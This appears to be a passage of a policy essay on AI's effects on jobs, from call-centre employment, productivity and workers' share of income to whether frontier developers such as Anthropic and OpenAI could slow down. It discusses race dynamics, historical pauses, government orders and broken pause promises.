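### Call centres

Call centres should be among the first workplaces where AI replaces workers, because much of their work is answering routine questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put worldwide headcount in October 2026 at 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in only the latest eight of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009.

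In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow in step with other office work. Since ChatGPT's launch it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing, so a general slump doesn't explain the change well. But companies may have moved customers to ordinary websites and apps, and Revelio's figures can't separate that effect from AI's.

Companies can also use AI as an excuse for other cost cuts. The call-centre operator TP aims to save €150–170 million a year through a programme that combines AI with other cost cuts. A manager who wants to please investors has good reason to credit AI for all the savings, even if most come from closing half-empty offices. Headcounts are better evidence than such announcements because they fall only if people leave and are not replaced.

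Moving work abroad is another explanation for job losses in rich countries. According to official figures cited by Contact Center Pipeline (2026), the number of American customer service representatives fell 3.7 percent, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that overseas call-centre employment was still growing fast. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* says that the Philippine industry nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million workers.

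However, most of those nine years came before modern chatbots. The industry nearly doubled over the whole period, so it grew by more than 7 percent a year on average. The Philippine industry association says its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). If both figures cover the same firms, growth had slowed to about 3 percent that year. The Philippines could therefore still be gaining jobs from richer countries while AI reduces the number of jobs worldwide.

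Revelio also tracked where workers went after leaving call centres in middle-income countries. Only 10.8 percent of those who moved found work in technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. This casts doubt on the hope that people whose tasks AI takes over will move up to better work.

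### Productivity and the share that goes to workers

If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, American companies should be producing much more per hour of work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (2026) that their output per hour was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years.

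A 2.1 percent rise in productivity means that companies could have produced the same output with about 2 percent fewer hours. If AI caused the entire rise, it saved about one working hour in 50 over the year. The true figure is probably lower, because companies also become more productive for reasons unrelated to AI. It could be higher only if other changes made companies less productive.

The average may hide larger changes in offices. According to Axios, the main white-collar industries, which produce more than 40 percent of American GDP, have increased their output since November 2022 while employing 1.9 percent fewer people. But a bank that hired 100 people too many in 2021 could also dismiss them without producing less. Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) attributes the job losses to over-hiring and streamlining as well as automation.

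The share of income that goes to workers is more worrying. International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (2026) that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. If the share for the full year is also below half, it will be the first such year since records began in 1929. In an economy of about $32 trillion, the difference between 49.6 and 50 percent is almost $130 billion a year.

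Workers' share of national income should fall if AI is replacing them, but AI could also lower that share without doing anyone's job. Companies are spending enormous sums on data centres. If this spending triples a chip maker's profits while its wage bill rises by only a fifth, workers' share of national income falls, even if nobody loses a job to AI. The modest growth in output per hour fits this explanation better than it fits the rapid replacement of workers.

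### Which pattern the data resemble

The data so far suggest that AI is mostly augmenting experienced workers but may be replacing young ones. Experienced workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI has kept pace with employment in other occupations, and those in their forties and older have done slightly better where people use AI collaboratively. But firms are hiring fewer young people for exposed work, and this shortfall has kept growing. It is largest where users hand over whole tasks to AI. Differences in education may account for about half of the shortfall, so AI's share remains uncertain. Both patterns could occur in the same office, since AI that makes a senior lawyer more productive can also do her junior colleagues' work.

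If AI mainly assists people, employers should eventually find new work for beginners, and the gap should narrow even as AI improves. The case for this view would be much weaker if experienced workers also fell behind in exposed occupations while those occupations kept producing more, especially if the pattern held after allowing for education. Workers aged 26 to 30 are the next group to watch, because many people whom firms didn't hire at 23 are now entering that age group without the experience that protected older workers. At the firms with records back to 2018, the group's employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen about 5 percentage points behind by June 2026, though this could still be due to chance.

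## Whether developers could slow down

People who can't get office work today would have more time to train for other work if AI improved more slowly. Developers usually reply that rivals would overtake any company that slowed down alone. The race argument depends on this claim, and events in 2026 provide a fair amount of evidence about it.

### How much time a lead can buy

The leading developers' rivals are close behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. The gap was wider in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October.

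Suppose a developer has a lead of *L* months and slows to a fraction *s* of its usual speed, while its closest rival continues at full speed. The number of months the rival needs to catch up is

*L* ÷ (1 − *s*).

| Leader's speed | Time to lose a 3-month lead | Time to lose a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 3 months | 1 year |
| Half speed | 6 months | 2 years |
| 80% of usual speed | 15 months | 5 years |

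A developer with a three-month lead that works at half speed for six months makes three months of progress instead of six. It can gain only three months for safety work before its rival catches up, however it spreads out the slowdown.

The formula may be too pessimistic, because followers can copy methods that the leader has already shown to work. If the leader slows down, the followers may have to slow down too. Raschka also compared only models that the public can use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have far more powerful models they haven't released. Their real lead may therefore be longer, unless their rivals are also holding models back.

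Slowing down could also be expensive. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to improve AI, and it has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. A company that stopped training new models could keep selling its old ones, but customers might leave once a rival offered something better.

Anthropic has begun a small test of whether developers could slow down. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company wanted time to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment work. He called the delay substantial because leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

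A six-week delay is half of a three-month lead, so if Anthropic keeps its position, the claim that nobody can slow down will look weaker, at least for short delays. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

### Biologists who paused and a state that cheated

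Scientists have held back a technology before. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other researchers publicly asked biologists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the results might be dangerous. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume.

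It helped that the pause was short and covered only some experiments. Few companies were trying to make money from the technique, and many laboratories depended on public agencies that could withhold their funding. Frontier AI also has few developers, but their investors expect them to grow quickly.

The 1972 treaty against biological weapons went much worse. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The treaty had no inspection system, and Russia didn't admit to the programme until 1992.

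Amodei's fear that authoritarian governments would break an agreement therefore has a precedent. But the United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, and the Soviet programme never gave Moscow a decisive advantage, partly because the United States still had nuclear weapons. A country that gave up advanced AI might have no such substitute, as the founders of Mechanize argue.

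### China's shortage of computing power

An AI treaty might be easier to enforce than a biological weapons treaty, because training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, while a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI sites had only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If a research group can make that estimate from outside, inspectors could probably check it.

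China's shortage of computing power would make it harder for China to race ahead if American companies slowed down. Chinese models aren't far behind despite the shortage, but following takes less computing power than leading, since the leader also uses computing power on experiments that fail. The shortage is therefore stronger evidence that China would struggle to build a large lead than that it couldn't catch up. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei himself now argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

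The two governments also agreed in September 2026 to a dialogue on AI, and Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said AI should remain under human control.

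This weakens the view that China won't discuss the dangers at all, though it doesn't limit how fast either country can develop AI. A hotline would also be useful under a later agreement, because each side would need to ask about suspicious activity before assuming the other had cheated.

### Government orders and agreements between companies

The US government has already forced a developer to hold back. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order in June had called only for voluntary access to new models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

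So for 19 days, no employer could use those two models to do anyone's job. Anthropic survived the interruption and took in more revenue from July to September than in the first half of the year. But it lost sales of only two models for a short time, and the government restrained its main rival too. The episode is good evidence that a government can delay releases quickly, but it provides little evidence about whether a company could survive a long halt in training.

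Competing developers can also sign the same agreement. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six of them joined Trump on 29 September in a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord was hardly a slowdown, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

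An agreement to slow down could break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from jointly limiting what they produce. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who suggests an agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act. That section can protect companies from antitrust claims when they cooperate under a plan the government has approved.

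Hammond thinks the leading American companies feel trapped in a prisoner's dilemma mainly with each other and less with China. If he is right, Congress or the president could remove much of the obstacle to slowing down without China's help.

Geoffrey Irving, who has led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, doesn't think developers face a prisoner's dilemma. He argues that the danger is now so great that a developer should stop even if it must stop alone, and that its example would make it easier for others to stop. Mowshowitz doesn't go that far, but says recent incidents have made him much less confident that Irving is wrong.

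### Promises to stop

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

This promise follows naturally from the race argument. If the goal is for a careful developer to build AGI first, it shouldn't matter much which one does. Altman's April 2026 principles omit the promise, although the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June.

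The omission mattered because at least one rival might soon reach the charter's two-year threshold. By October, Demis Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years. But OpenAI would have to decide that the rival was careful enough, and Altman started the company partly because he didn't want Google to build AGI first. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) argues that AI companies are racing mainly because they fear each other. If that fear keeps OpenAI from trusting any rival, its promise to help one will have little effect.

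Other developers have promised to stop if their systems become too dangerous. In a letter that Mowshowitz reprints, Senator Bernie Sanders reminded the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta of these promises and told them to keep their word.

| Promise | What the company did later |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018: stop competing with a safer project close to AGI | Left the promise out of its 2026 principles |
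| Anthropic, 2023: pause scaling or delay deployment if its safety procedures can't keep up | Added conditions to the promise in February 2026 |
| OpenAI, 2025: halt development at a "critical" level of capability until strong safeguards are in place | Applied that level to its Astra model, locked it down and later released it |

OpenAI may have kept the last promise by putting strong safeguards in place before releasing Astra, but an outsider would need to see them to know.

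According to *The pause Anthropic deleted*, a web article critical of the company, Anthropic now promises to pause only if its leaders judge both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the danger is "material". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could become less safe.

The first condition makes some sense, because only a company with a lead has time to spare. But if every developer adopted it, at most one would have to pause, and in a close race perhaps none would consider itself ahead.

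### What the calls for a slower pace ask for

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both said the industry might need to slow down. OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki wanted an international organisation that could help the world coordinate action, including "slowing frontier development when needed". They didn't define when that would be, and the automated AI researcher they want to build would speed up development. The two goals are compatible, but OpenAI set a target date only for the automated researcher.

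Four days earlier, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had discussed how AI was speeding up its own development. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) interprets the report as a call for major laboratories to slow down or pause, and notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its share sale days before. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* says Anthropic asked laboratories only to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin building their successors. This second account fits Anthropic's conduct better, since the company carried on developing AI.

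In July, employees of several companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei later used the same phrase for his own plan, but the letter isn't an Anthropic document. A 28 July copy of the signatures (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) lists 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter.

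The letter says society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026), but it doesn't demand an immediate slowdown. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. This request is a good answer to people who say a slowdown would be impossible to enforce, because the tools might make enforcement possible.

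Even a successful slowdown might not help workers much. Dean Ball, who signed the letter, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. An accountant would then have less time to retrain than if AI kept improving at its current rate.

Amodei went further in September and called for an actual slowdown. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, considered it the first time a laboratory had committed to acting without waiting for others, but called the steps modest. At that point Anthropic had promised only to admit outside evaluators, which doesn't by itself slow development.

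In November Anthropic added a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind every developer, Parekh reports.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days almost laughable. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85.

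For the sake of argument, Häggström assumes that AI needs six more generations to reach a far more dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. Only the longer waits would come close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

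### Staff who want to stop

More than two dozen sources told Mills about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful models. Some people want training to stop altogether, while others think the problem is fixable. Employees with direct knowledge of the issue fear that executives will put profit first.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Both companies have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Withholding them would protect some jobs for a while, because employers couldn't buy the models. But the developers could still use them to build better ones, so workers might later face a larger and more sudden change.

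Anonymous sources can't show how common these views are, so the letter is a better guide. Its 533 Anthropic signatories would make up about a tenth of the 5,300 people the company employed in September, though signing a letter about future options is much easier than refusing to train a model.

Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry in September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, stayed at the company, though Herbst reports that he agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent.

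In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged employees who care about safety to quit. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a company that lost many of them would probably have to slow down, whatever its chief executive thought of the race argument. But they would have to stop working on frontier AI altogether, as Coxon did, because joining a rival would speed up that company instead.

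Their departure could also make the remaining work more dangerous. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, and 20 of them check models for dangerous behaviour. If those 20 leave, the other 80 can train the next model almost as fast, with nobody checking it. Bengio's advice would work better if people who make models more capable left too.

### What a believer would do

A developer will keep building while its rivals do, whether it sincerely believes the race argument or merely finds it useful. Its sincerity should make a difference to how it behaves when it can't use the race as an excuse.

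A company that sincerely believes it can't slow down because rivals would get ahead would welcome a strict law that bound every competitor, while a company using that argument as an excuse would find a reason to oppose the law. Amodei's proposal for a wait of 60 to 90 days is evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, especially since the company depends heavily on using AI to improve AI. Lobbying for the wait when Congress considers a bill would be stronger evidence. Opposing the Sanders–Casar bill wouldn't prove bad faith, because a company could support a slowdown and still reject a permanent ban.

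A developer that believed its own justification would also use any lead it had to make its systems safer. Anthropic's six-week delay fits this. Its 14-day wait is weaker evidence, because a company would lose little by waiting that long whether or not it believed the justification. If Anthropic gained a 12-month lead and still offered to wait only two weeks, fear of being overtaken would be a poor explanation for not waiting longer.

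A developer can take some precautions with almost no loss of speed. It could let independent evaluators see how it trains its models, as Anthropic has begun to do, and announce in advance what evidence would make it stop. OpenAI could explain what it means by "when needed" without falling behind Google or China.

A more careful rival pulling ahead would be the hardest test of a developer's sincerity. A developer that believed its own justification should then be willing to help the rival, as OpenAI promised in 2018, even if it lost customers and disappointed investors. One that wanted to win for its own sake would insist that no rival was careful enough. OpenAI could make its promise more credible by letting an independent panel make that judgment, just as it agreed to let one verify any claim that it had built AGI.
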